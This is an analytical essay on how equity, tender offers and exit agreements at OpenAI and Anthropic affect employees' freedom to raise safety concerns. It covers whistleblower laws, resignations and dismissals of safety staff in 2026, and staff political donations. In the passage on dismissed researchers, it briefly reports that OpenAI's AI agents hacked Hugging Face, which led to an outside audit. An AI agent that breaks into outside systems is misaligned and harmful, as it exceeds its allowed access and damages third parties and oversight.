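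OpenAI could also keep former employees out of its tender offers, which were their only way to sell their equity, so people who had signed the exit agreement still had a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Goldman (2024) reports in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday* that earlier sales had made it harder for former employees to take part and had penalised those who joined competitors.

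Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to build powerful AI responsibly. *OpenAI #8*, a June 2024 commentary, includes his public statement. He wrote that he and his wife had thought hard about the exit agreement and decided his freedom to speak mattered more than the equity. He told OpenAI he could not sign because he considered the policy unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

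The equity was worth nearly $2 million, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Kokotajlo estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. Under log utility, losing 85% of one's wealth lowers utility by 1.90, slightly less than halving that wealth three times would.

Kokotajlo was ready to accept this loss even though, as he wrote at the time, he was not yet sure what he would want to say. The confidentiality terms he had accepted on joining also still bound him. His refusal shows that a person with strong convictions may not need large savings to act on them, but it gives little evidence of how the colleagues who signed would have behaved if they had been richer.

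Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed that spring, faced a less coercive choice than Kokotajlo, who expected to lose stock that had already vested. By Aschenbrenner's account, which *OpenAI #8* summarises, the dismissal came just before his first stock vested. The company offered him equity worth close to $1 million if he signed the exit documents, and he refused. Companies often pay departing staff extra for signing such documents, and people who decline keep what they had already earned.

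### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI told Vox that it would not take anyone's equity for refusing to sign. When Vox's reporter, Kelsey Piper, asked whether this was a change of policy, a spokesperson replied that the statement "reflects reality". Several former employees told Piper that it would be a big change.

The day after Vox's report, Altman wrote that "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop", according to Business Insider. He apologised for the contracts and said he had not known about the threat to take back equity. Four days later, Vox published leaked documents that cast doubt on this. Gizmodo reports that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents containing the threat. One of these documents, from April 2023, set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity. Altman may have signed without reading every clause, but his signature makes it harder to blame the terms on junior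 staff.

OpenAI then told former employees, in a memo seen by CNBC, that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also said it would not enforce promises not to criticise the company or recruit its staff. Because the memo covered people who had refused to sign, Kokotajlo should have been able to keep his equity after all.

In June, OpenAI also changed its rules on share sales. It told staff that current and former employees could now take part equally in its annual tender offers, according to a CNBC report that Goldman quotes.

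Critics still found OpenAI's statements incomplete. OpenAI may never have cancelled anyone's vested equity, but the threat of cancellation could still keep employees quiet. Those who signed kept their stock and stayed silent, so OpenAI had nothing to cancel. *OpenAI #8* also objected that saying the company did not intend to enforce the promises was different from releasing people from them.

The statement about cancelled equity did not address share sales either. That summer, a group of US senators asked OpenAI to commit to removing any contract terms that could penalise employees for raising concerns in public, such as the power to keep them out of tender offers. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled vested equity, but did not address tender offers.

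OpenAI may have left this out because its lawyers were cautious. It had already told staff that former employees could take part, and barring a well-known critic would have caused another scandal. But former employees deciding whether to speak could not be sure that OpenAI would still let them take part if they did. An explicit promise to the senators would have reassured them, with little downside for the company.

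### Former employees in later sales

In the next tender offer, in December 2024, OpenAI's terms for current and former employees were not fully equal. Current employees could each sell up to $10 million of eligible stock. If staff offered more than the buyer wanted, current employees had priority, and former employees could count on selling only $2 million each. This could have happened because the buyer, SoftBank, had agreed to take $1.6 billion of the $2 billion that was eligible. In the worst case, a former employee with $10 million of stock would have had to keep $8 million that a current employee with the same holding could sell.

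The priority rule applied to all former employees, whatever they had said about the company, so it did not punish criticism directly. But it made leaving more expensive, and many people feel able to criticise an employer only after they have left.

The penalty for joining a competitor seems to have ended by then. Goldman notes that three of Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI in 2021, appeared to meet the conditions for selling. Former employees sold shares in October 2025 and August 2026. There is no well-documented case of OpenAI barring someone from a sale for criticising it.

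Former employees still depend on the company's decisions. In July, Fortune (2026) interviewed Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started a company. His vested equity made up a "huge proportion" of his net worth, and he was "stressing about what's going to happen to it". This is evidence that the dependence worries former employees, but not that it keeps them quiet, since Ho discussed the AI labs' financial weaknesses in the same interview.

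### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, where one still did. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns to anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

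- Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or retaliate for such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit".
- Current and former staff should have an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- Companies should support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
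- Companies should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The first principle is worded broadly enough to cover share sales. Vested stock is an economic benefit, and a lab hinders that benefit when it excludes the stock's owner from a tender offer.

All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, as did two former ones. They still feared speaking under their own names even though OpenAI had by then promised not to cancel equity. But current employees could still lose their jobs and unvested stock, so their anonymity does not show that they were worried about share sales in particular.

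Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, objected that the letter would let safety staff disclose confidential information whenever they judged it right. He argued that this could be dangerous and that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings. He thought a narrower right to discuss risks without revealing confidential material would have been enough. His objection is strongest against the fourth principle and barely applies to the first, because a company can punish criticism that contains no secrets.

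Newton complained in Platformer that the signatories offered few specific allegations, though he accepted that their agreements might explain why. OpenAI responded that "rigorous debate is crucial", and it had set up a hotline for anonymous concerns. A hotline helps people who want the company to fix a problem, but it doesn't help a former employee who wants to warn the public and still be able to sell stock afterwards.

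### California law

American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report violations of the law. California's general statute, for example, covers employees who report violations to a government agency or inside their company, as the Institute for Law & AI explains. Kokotajlo's main worry was that OpenAI would be careless with a technology that few laws covered, so such a statute would have helped him little.

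California's SB 53, which came into force at the start of 2026, goes further. According to Plural Policy, a service that tracks legislation, its whistleblower clause bars developers of advanced AI models from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act. The clause also bars them from using a contract or policy to prevent such a report. The employee may report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

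Companies must also give staff an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

Sayidali and colleagues note that SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if it involves more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Act also limits covered employees to those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would exclude most engineers at a lab.

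The Act does not mention share sales, but a court could reasonably call it retaliation if a lab excluded a safety researcher from a tender offer because she had written to the attorney general. Her claim would be weaker if she had already left the company, because the clause refers to employees. The clause would not protect her if she had instead spoken to a newspaper, as Kokotajlo did.

### The SEC's rule against silencing agreements

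The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, forbids companies from impeding reports to it. An agreement that discourages such reports violates the SEC's Rule 21F-17 even if it never silences anyone. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in its 2024 financial year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty.

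This approach suits share sales well because it covers threats as well as punishment. A lab that told staff it would exclude anyone who contacted the SEC from share sales would probably break the rule, even if it never excluded anybody. In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards, according to Longterm Wiki.

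However, the rule protects only communication with the SEC, which enforces securities law. A researcher could use it to report that a lab had misled investors about a model's safety, but it would not protect a researcher who told the public that the lab had released a model too early.

### The federal AI whistleblower bill

The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements helped persuade lawmakers that AI employees needed their own whistleblower law, according to the Institute for Law & AI. U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) almost exactly a year after Vox first reported on the agreements. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had passed neither by August 2026.

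The bill would protect staff who report a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody had broken a law. It would cover former employees and forbid discrimination in the terms of employment or "post-employment". A former employee could argue that access to tender offers is a term of post-employment, but the text mentions neither equity nor share sales. The bill also covers only reports to officials, Congress or people inside the company, so a former employee who lost access after criticising the lab in public would have no claim under it.

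Lawyers disagree about how much stock the bill would protect even in simpler cases. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) think a dismissed whistleblower could probably recover lost vested equity. But they warn that courts often treat damages for lost stock as speculative, and that one court recently ruled that stock options are not wages. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch worked on both analyses, so the two are not independent.

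The bill's remedies are especially poorly suited to exclusion from a share sale. The bill would give a successful whistleblower twice the back pay they were owed, but a former employee excluded from a tender offer has lost no pay, so they would get nothing from this remedy. They would have to ask for compensatory damages or for "any other appropriate remedy", such as a place in the next sale.

They might also struggle to show any loss. OpenAI's shares rose by as much as 46% in the five months after the October 2025 sale, so by March a person kept out of it would have looked richer on paper than if they had sold. The harm would have been keeping a risk they wanted to shed and going without the cash from the sale in the meantime, which is harder to value than lost salary.

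Whistleblowers would also have to complain to the Secretary of Labor first, and could go to court only if 180 days passed without a final decision. The press first reported OpenAI's December 2024 sale in November, and sellers had until 24 December to decide, so the sale would have been over for months by the time a court heard the case.

A whistleblower excluded from a share sale would also struggle to prove the lab's motive, even though they would only have to show that their report contributed to the decision. The lab could point to a general rule that excluded other people too, such as priority for current employees. Motive is hard to establish even in a dismissal. For example, OpenAI and a safety executive it dismissed in January 2026 disagree about whether her objections to a product launch played any part in her dismissal.

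Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to name equity clawbacks, in which a company takes stock back, as a form of retaliation. This change would cover a case like Kokotajlo's if he had reported to an official, but it might not cover exclusion from a share sale, because the company takes no stock back.

A newer House bill has a wider scope. The Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) announced it on 9 October. The bill would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at any current or former workplace that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can regulate. Like the Senate bill, it was still a proposal when announced.

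Therefore, no law in force expressly stops a lab from leaving a critic out of a share sale. SB 53 and the SEC's rule might prevent this for some people who report to the authorities. The main protection for people who speak publicly is the company's own promise.

### Cash in hand and access to the next sale

The employee from the first worked example has $9.5 million after tax: $0.5 million in savings, $6 million in vested stock and $3 million in unvested stock. Selling $2 million of shares turns $1.2 million of the vested stock into cash. The table shows how much the employee's log utility would fall in two cases if the lab dismissed them for speaking out. In one, they keep their vested stock and can still sell it. In the other, they lose it or can never sell it.

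| | Vested stock stays safe and saleable | Vested stock becomes worthless to its owner |
|---|---|---|
| No shares sold | 0.38 | 2.94 |
| After selling $2 million of shares | 0.38 | 1.72 |

When a lab can destroy the value of vested stock, a completed sale gives employees a lot of protection against pressure to stay quiet, because they already have the cash. Supporters of tender offers are right about this. As before, the sale makes no difference when the vested stock is safe.

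But the seller whose remaining stock is under threat still has much more to fear than a colleague who has sold nothing and whose stock is safe. Guaranteed access to future sales would reduce what an employee stands to lose by speaking out far more than the cash does. The right-hand column is an extreme case, since a lab is more likely to exclude a critic from one or two sales than permanently. The smaller threat works in the same way but has a smaller effect.

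A share sale therefore frees staff to speak out only if doing so doesn't stop them from selling more shares later. Anthropic's listing largely meets this condition for vested shares once their lock-up ends. OpenAI staff will depend on the company's goodwill to sell shares at least until it lists.

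## Who has spoken out or left, and what does that do to safety culture?

During 2026, employees of several AI labs resigned over safety or publicly criticised their employers. At least one left before any of his stock at the lab had vested, while others had worked long enough to have earned a great deal.

### What the dissenters had to lose

Jacob Coxon, the best known of them, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces his resignation post. Coxon wrote that he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training an AI model, and that neither company was acting responsibly.

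He had been at Anthropic for four months. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, staff there must stay for six months before any stock vests, so he gave up his whole grant. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills. His first shares would have vested in about November, the month the company listed.

The size of Coxon's grant is unknown, and so is how long he would otherwise have stayed. If Anthropic's stock vests evenly over four years, two more months of work would have earned him an eighth of the grant, or $500,000 of a hypothetical $4 million. Earning the rest would have taken another three and a half years.

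Coxon still owns stock in OpenAI. If he moved straight from one lab to the other, he worked at OpenAI for about two years and eight months, while its valuation rose roughly tenfold. The stock he kept could be worth far more than the stock he gave up. He may also have sold some OpenAI shares in the company's tender offers, and that cash could have made it easier to give up the other stock. He still has money at risk, because he needs OpenAI's consent to sell his remaining shares and he accused the company of recklessness in the same post.

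David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and gave his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October. He had written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Robinson argued that OpenAI finds problems by trial and error, which guarantees occasional failures, and that these failures grow as the models become more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Robinson wanted labs to use layers of backup, as nuclear power plants do, to stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers.

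Robinson's holdings are also unknown, but his length of service suggests that he kept much more than he lost. He joined in about the spring of 2023, when OpenAI was worth roughly a thirtieth of its August 2026 valuation. On an ordinary four-year schedule, seven-eighths of his first grant would have vested by the time he left, though he would have forfeited the unvested part of any later grants.

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns* (2026) reports that in the essay Robinson called himself one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. If his three and a half years there counts as a long time, most of his colleagues had joined too recently to sell much stock under a rule that they hold it for two years.

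Mills notes that researchers have also resigned from Google over safety, after years of work and presumably with vested stock. Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, so they could sell vested shares without asking their employer. Alphabet also earns much of its money from advertising, so its employees' wealth depends less on the growth of AI.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

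OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on its safety team. The news broke on 1 October. The company said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information.

Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an independent AI evaluation group that was auditing the incident at OpenAI's request. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not link the dismissals to METR or the hack.

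Korbak gave a different account, writing that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he considered his job. Wang wrote that the company cited her access to an executive's email, which she said it had given her for recruiting work and had not acted on her request to remove. In a joint letter on 8 October, the three also denied leaking concerns to the press about how well OpenAI could monitor one of its models.

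Outsiders do not have enough information to say who is right. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the material concerned the design of OpenAI's infrastructure. A company can have good reasons to keep such details secret, even from a safety organisation. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI wrote on X that California's whistleblower protections do not cover people who give information to private groups, and probably should not.

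The amount of stock the three held is unknown. They would have lost any unvested shares if they had been dismissed. When they published their letter, OpenAI still controlled whether they could sell any vested shares.

Other departures were less disputed. Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher, left Anthropic in February with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. At least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI left publicly within about a week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Anthropic was preparing its $350 billion tender offer that month, but it is unknown whether Sharma sold shares in it.

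### Why these cases cannot show what cash does

News reports cover employees who speak out, but nobody counts the ones who keep quiet. Suppose 1,000 employees have serious worries about their lab, and 400 of them have cash from a tender offer. If 2% of those with cash speak out and 1% of the others do, there will be eight dissenters with cash and six without. In this example, cash has doubled an employee's chance of speaking out, but someone who looked only at the 14 dissenters would think it hardly mattered.

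People who give up stock are also unusually committed. In the earlier formula, an employee objects when the value of speaking is greater than what they expect to lose by it. Coxon left even though he forfeited a whole grant, so he would probably have left even if he had somewhat more or less money in the bank. Cash makes a difference only to employees close to the threshold, who are worried but unsure whether objecting is worth the loss, and few of them make the news.

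Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had just seen a run of safety incidents when they protested, which explains the timing better than OpenAI's share buyback does. OpenAI staff were openly challenging their leaders within weeks of the company buying back $7 billion of stock in August. But Anthropic employees protested at the same time, and their last tender offer had been early in the year.

OpenAI could run a better test with its own records. Its October 2025 sale had a two-year condition, so the company could compare employees who narrowly qualified with those who narrowly missed out, counting how many in each group resigned or raised formal objections over the next year. The two groups would have similar jobs and stock but different amounts of cash. Because OpenAI had only 770 employees in November 2023, the groups would be small and the comparison could detect only a large effect.

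### Does giving up stock make a warning more credible?

Coxon had a reason to mention his lost stock, because some sceptics suspect that AI employees exaggerate the dangers of their products to make them seem powerful, which could raise their company's valuation. Someone who owns no Anthropic stock cannot profit from raising Anthropic's valuation this way.

The loss is also evidence that he meant what he said, because few people would give up a valuable grant for a belief they did not hold. Economists call this a costly signal. Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that the pressure to race would make it cut corners in future. His willingness to give up the grant does not make that forecast more accurate.

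Coxon criticised both OpenAI and Anthropic, and stricter rules for the whole industry would probably have lowered the value of his OpenAI stock. That weakens the suspicion that he also stood to gain as a shareholder, because a scandal at Anthropic just before its IPO could have helped OpenAI, its main rival.

Several of his colleagues endorsed his warning while they still worked at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that this set his resignation apart from earlier ones. The colleagues did so about ten weeks before the listing, when they had a job and a large payout to protect, so the prospect of a sale did not silence everyone. But a few exceptions are weak evidence about the rest of a company with more than 5,000 employees.

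Resigning in protest is a smaller financial sacrifice for a researcher with $10 million in savings than for a colleague who leaves with almost nothing, so the public learns less from it about the strength of the researcher's conviction. Tender offers could therefore lead to more public warnings but make each one slightly less persuasive.

### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy members of an organisation can leave ("exit") or stay and try to change things ("voice"). A believable threat to leave makes voice more effective, but people who can leave easily may not bother to complain first.

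Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's state railway stayed inefficient even though lorries competed with it. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained the loudest, switched to lorries. The railway could survive without their money, and it no longer had to listen to their complaints.

Cash from share sales could make some employees at a lab more willing to speak out and allow some to leave. Suppose 200 employees are worried about safety and 60 of them are willing to argue openly. After a tender offer, 40 more feel secure enough to join them, which makes 100 open critics.

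| Who leaves after the tender offer | Open critics still at the lab |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 |
| 50 of the worried employees, chosen at random | 75 |
| 50 of the open critics | 50 |

If departures are random, the lab still ends up with more open critics than the 60 it had before the sale. It ends up with fewer if the people most willing to speak are the ones who leave, as with Hirschman's railway customers. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why someone judging the effect on safety culture would need to know who resigned as well as how many.

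There is reason to expect the less favourable pattern at Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the company's early employees came from the AI safety community. They own far more stock than recent hires and have had more opportunities to sell it. Share sales have therefore given the people who established the company's safety culture the most freedom to leave.

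Growth can weaken a safety culture even if nobody leaves. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic had at times struggled to keep its focus on safety as it grew from a small group of researchers to more than 5,000 people. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company remained true to its vision of putting safety first.

After a series of safety researchers left OpenAI in 2024, Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about risks, according to Fortune (2024). The departures may have left fewer people to defend such research, but some researchers may also have left because publishing it was difficult, so cause and effect are hard to separate.

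Cash does less to make an employee's threat to leave believable, which is the other half of Hirschman's argument. A leading researcher with offers from three rivals can already make that threat. The cash matters more to an employee with few savings and no other offer, but a lab can usually replace that employee more easily. Share sales therefore mainly strengthen threats from employees whom managers are less worried about losing, unless many of those employees act together.

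### Staff pressure in autumn 2026

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that a small group of prominent researchers gained unusual influence over OpenAI and other labs that autumn. They disputed company strategy in public and challenged executives in private. More than 1,000 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also backed a petition for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing the development of the most capable models.

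OpenAI employees told Curi they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at a late stage, a California bill that would require independent audits. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned political donation after some researchers criticised the group due to receive it. Anthropic researchers complicated their company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

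OpenAI gave a different explanation for its change of policy. A spokesperson said the company valued internal debate but ultimately based its positions on what it was seeing in its own technology. Curi's sources also said that executives were responding to public hostility towards AI and closer scrutiny of safety incidents. Executives might have changed the policy without the staff, so it is hard to say how much the researchers contributed.

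The researchers had leverage mainly because few people can do their work. Competition for talent had pushed pay packages for the most sought-after into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies' chief executives had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such people. This is voice backed by the threat of exit, as Hirschman described it, but a researcher who had never sold a share would have nearly as much leverage.

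OpenAI's dismissal of the three safety researchers may have made their colleagues more cautious. The three wrote in their letter that communications about the case were making current employees afraid to speak up. They had an interest in saying this, and OpenAI maintains that they broke its rules. But when a company does not explain which conversations with outsiders broke the rules, employees may decide that all such conversations are risky.

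Selling shares does little to reduce that kind of fear. For the employee in the worked example, dismissal would lower log utility by 0.38 whether or not they had sold $2 million of shares, as long as their vested stock was safe. If the employee's estimate of the chance of dismissal rises from 5% to 20%, the expected loss rises from 0.019 to 0.076. Unlike a share sale, a clear rule about what staff may tell an outside evaluator could reverse that increase.

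### Should worried employees leave?

Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, published an open letter to lab employees in the newsletter Transformer on 8 October. *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026) addresses the researchers he trained and those who learned from his work.

Bengio wrote that he had spent years playing down colleagues' warnings because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. He called this motivated reasoning, meaning that he believed what he needed to in order to continue the work he loved. Selling shares does nothing about this bias, because an employee with no financial stake in a lab can still enjoy the research, admire their colleagues and want to think that the work is safe.

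The main argument for staying is that insiders know more and can act sooner. They see models before release and hear about incidents the company has not disclosed. If everyone who worries about safety leaves, people who worry less will make the decisions. The staff pressure that autumn also depended on researchers who had stayed.

Hirschman saw another reason to stay when an organisation can harm everybody, including those who leave. A customer can escape a bad railway by switching to lorries, but a researcher who leaves a lab is still exposed to whatever it builds. Hirschman also warned that managers can tame a critic who stays by treating them as the official dissenter. Everyone expects the objections, listens politely and carries on, while the critic feels they have done their duty.

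The best choice partly depends on the employee's job. Coxon worked on pretraining, so his departure removed scarce skill from the work of making models more capable. When a safety researcher leaves, the lab loses some of its ability to find problems, unless it can hire someone equally good. Bengio's advice is therefore easier to defend for staff who build capabilities than for those who test them.

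Some people leave to influence the labs from outside. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading lab to invest too little in safety. He thinks Anthropic avoided an incident as serious as the Hugging Face hack partly through luck. At METR, he can use what he learned at Anthropic to judge several labs.

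But outside evaluators depend on the labs for access. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, only six days of access, according to Nolan's report on the dismissals. An evaluator also needs someone inside who understands the systems and will answer questions fully, as Korbak was supposed to do. The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to justify giving auditors less access. If most safety-minded staff followed Bengio's advice, the evaluators would gain experienced recruits but have fewer people inside the labs to help them.

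Share sales make his advice easier to follow. By giving researchers a cash cushion, the sales probably encourage them to leave the industry more than to argue inside it. That is good for outside organisations, but the lab's safety culture could suffer if the lab does not replace the critics it loses.

### Hiring for mission over money

Anthropic tries to protect its culture by selecting people who would accept a financial loss for its mission. In an earlier *Scoop* in August, Mills (2026) first reported the interview question about the company abandoning its AI ambitions and its stock falling to zero. A source told her that Dario Amodei doubted whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons.

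The question is asked in a "culture interview" that every candidate has with an Anthropic employee, in which candidates also describe a moral dilemma they have faced. Interviewers work from suggested questions instead of a fixed script, which may be why some candidates remembered being asked about a stock collapse and others about a more general choice between safety and revenue. Two former employees said the question was introduced after their time there, but posts on Blind suggest that candidates were already hearing it in 2025.

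Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching, which makes the interview a less useful test of whether they care about the mission. Suppose 60% of applicants care mainly about the mission, and 90% of them pass the interview. If only 30% of the other applicants pass, 82% of the people Anthropic hires will care mainly about the mission. If coaching raises the others' pass rate to 60%, that figure drops to 69%, not much better than the 60% Anthropic would get by picking applicants at random.

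A candidate who answers honestly may still feel differently three years later, with $10 million of stock and a mortgage. Anthropic could learn more by asking current employees the same question anonymously, before and after they sell shares.

The founders now have more financial security than a new hire. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each sold about $280 million of shares around the IPO, according to *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026). After tax at 40%, each would have about $168 million even if their remaining shares became worthless. Dario Amodei has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The sale made that promise less frightening to keep, though keeping it could still cost him more than $20 billion on paper.

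Amodei also tries to influence other labs through hiring. When a candidate joins because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026) quotes him saying that a rival gets "really sick of it" after five such messages and ends up doing the same thing. In Hirschman's terms, the candidate combines exit with voice, because the rival learns why it lost them. The evidence that this works comes from Amodei, who benefits when people think of Anthropic as the responsible employer.

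### Departures since Anthropic's IPO

In *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo asked on the day the shares began trading whether the listing would cause employees to leave. By early December it was still too soon to answer. Sina's *Anthropic刚上市就遭 “失血”！Claude Code核心再传跳槽OpenAI* (2026) reported a rumour that Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, was about to join OpenAI. But he had announced his departure in October, before the listing, and a move to a competitor would be a poor example of an employee giving up AI money to protest.

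On the day of the listing, Coxon spoke outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to more than 100 protesters who wanted a ban on AI systems that autonomously build more powerful ones. Anthropic's staff had just become far richer on paper, but most could sell only a tenth of their stock.

The lock-up gives employees little reason to stay, because its limits on selling also apply to people who have left. Unvested stock gives them a stronger reason, and they can now look up its value every day.

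More people may leave after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results, when the lock-up lets them sell much more of their stock. If resignations then rise mainly among employees with a lot of vested stock, that would suggest cash makes people freer to leave. What they do next would help show whether they left over safety concerns, to start companies or to retire.

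## Do staff use the money to back regulation and safety work?

Employees who stay at a lab can still use their money to support regulating it. Before the 2026 elections to Congress, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic gave to candidates who favour stricter AI laws and to groups supporting them, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, funded the opposing side. Campaigns must disclose the names and employers of donors who have given them more than $200, so outsiders can count these gifts, unlike complaints made inside a lab.

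### Who gave to whom

Much of the money went into the congressional race of Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, which imposes safety and reporting rules on the largest AI developers. A super PAC called Leading the Future opposed him. Super PACs may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate's campaign. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with a $100 million plan to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties. Its backers included Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

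Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that Leading the Future spent about $8.2 million against Bores. Groups that wanted stronger safeguards spent more than $19 million supporting him, but he narrowly lost the primary in June. Leading the Future denies that it wants to prevent all AI regulation and says it supports federal rules.

In *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s*, written for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, Pho and Waldron (2026) analysed federal filings from January 2025 to June 2026. The table combines their figures with Fearn's and with an election tracker run by the newsletter Transformer. Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC for tech workers and unions, launched in June 2026 to counter the industry's money (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). Dream NYC and Public First also worked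 to elect Bores. Scott Wiener, another candidate for Congress, led the effort to pass California's SB 53.

| Donors | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Leading the Future | $25m |
| Seven OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance | over $215,000 |
| One OpenAI employee | Dream NYC | $200,000 |
| 16 OpenAI employees | Bores's campaign | $86,000 |
| 17 OpenAI employees | Wiener's campaign | $93,000 |
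| Anthropic, the company | Public First | $40m |
| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1m |
| Five other Anthropic employees | Public First | $2.2m |
| One Anthropic employee | Dream NYC | $790,000 |
| 45 Anthropic employees | Bores's campaign | $254,000 |
| 34 Anthropic employees | Wiener's campaign | about $200,000 |

Most of the money from OpenAI's staff came from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a research engineer who has worked on reducing AI's harms to society. He gave $200,000 each to Guardrails Alliance and Dream NYC, and $28,000 to three candidates. He told WIRED that four years of safety research could go to waste unless it led to rules that hold companies accountable.

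Fearn adds that people who listed OpenAI as their employer gave about $220,000 directly to Bores, Wiener and a third candidate, Manny Rutinel. Including the gifts to the two super PACs, these employees gave about $635,000, two-thirds of it from Cerón Uribe. Brockman and his wife gave about 40 times that total to the opposing super PAC, Leading the Future.

More people gave at Anthropic, but a few large donors gave most of the money there too. Transformer counts $5.29 million from individuals at the company, of which six people, including Amodei, gave $4.1 million to political groups. The 45 employees who gave directly to Bores were fewer than 1% of Anthropic's staff when it listed. We can therefore learn about a few dozen committed people from the filings, but much less about the thousands of colleagues who gave nothing.

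### Brockman's second $25 million

OpenAI staff challenged their leaders over Leading the Future before their own gifts to Guardrails Alliance were reported. At a tense meeting in May 2026, they pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to clarify OpenAI's relationship with Leading the Future, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

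OpenAI responded publicly on 1 June in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), writing that it had never donated to a super PAC, that Brockman's support was personal and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". It added that employees were free to make their own political donations. Jason Wolfe, an alignment researcher who gave $5,000 to Guardrails Alliance, welcomed the statement and said he disliked a lot of what he had heard about Leading the Future.

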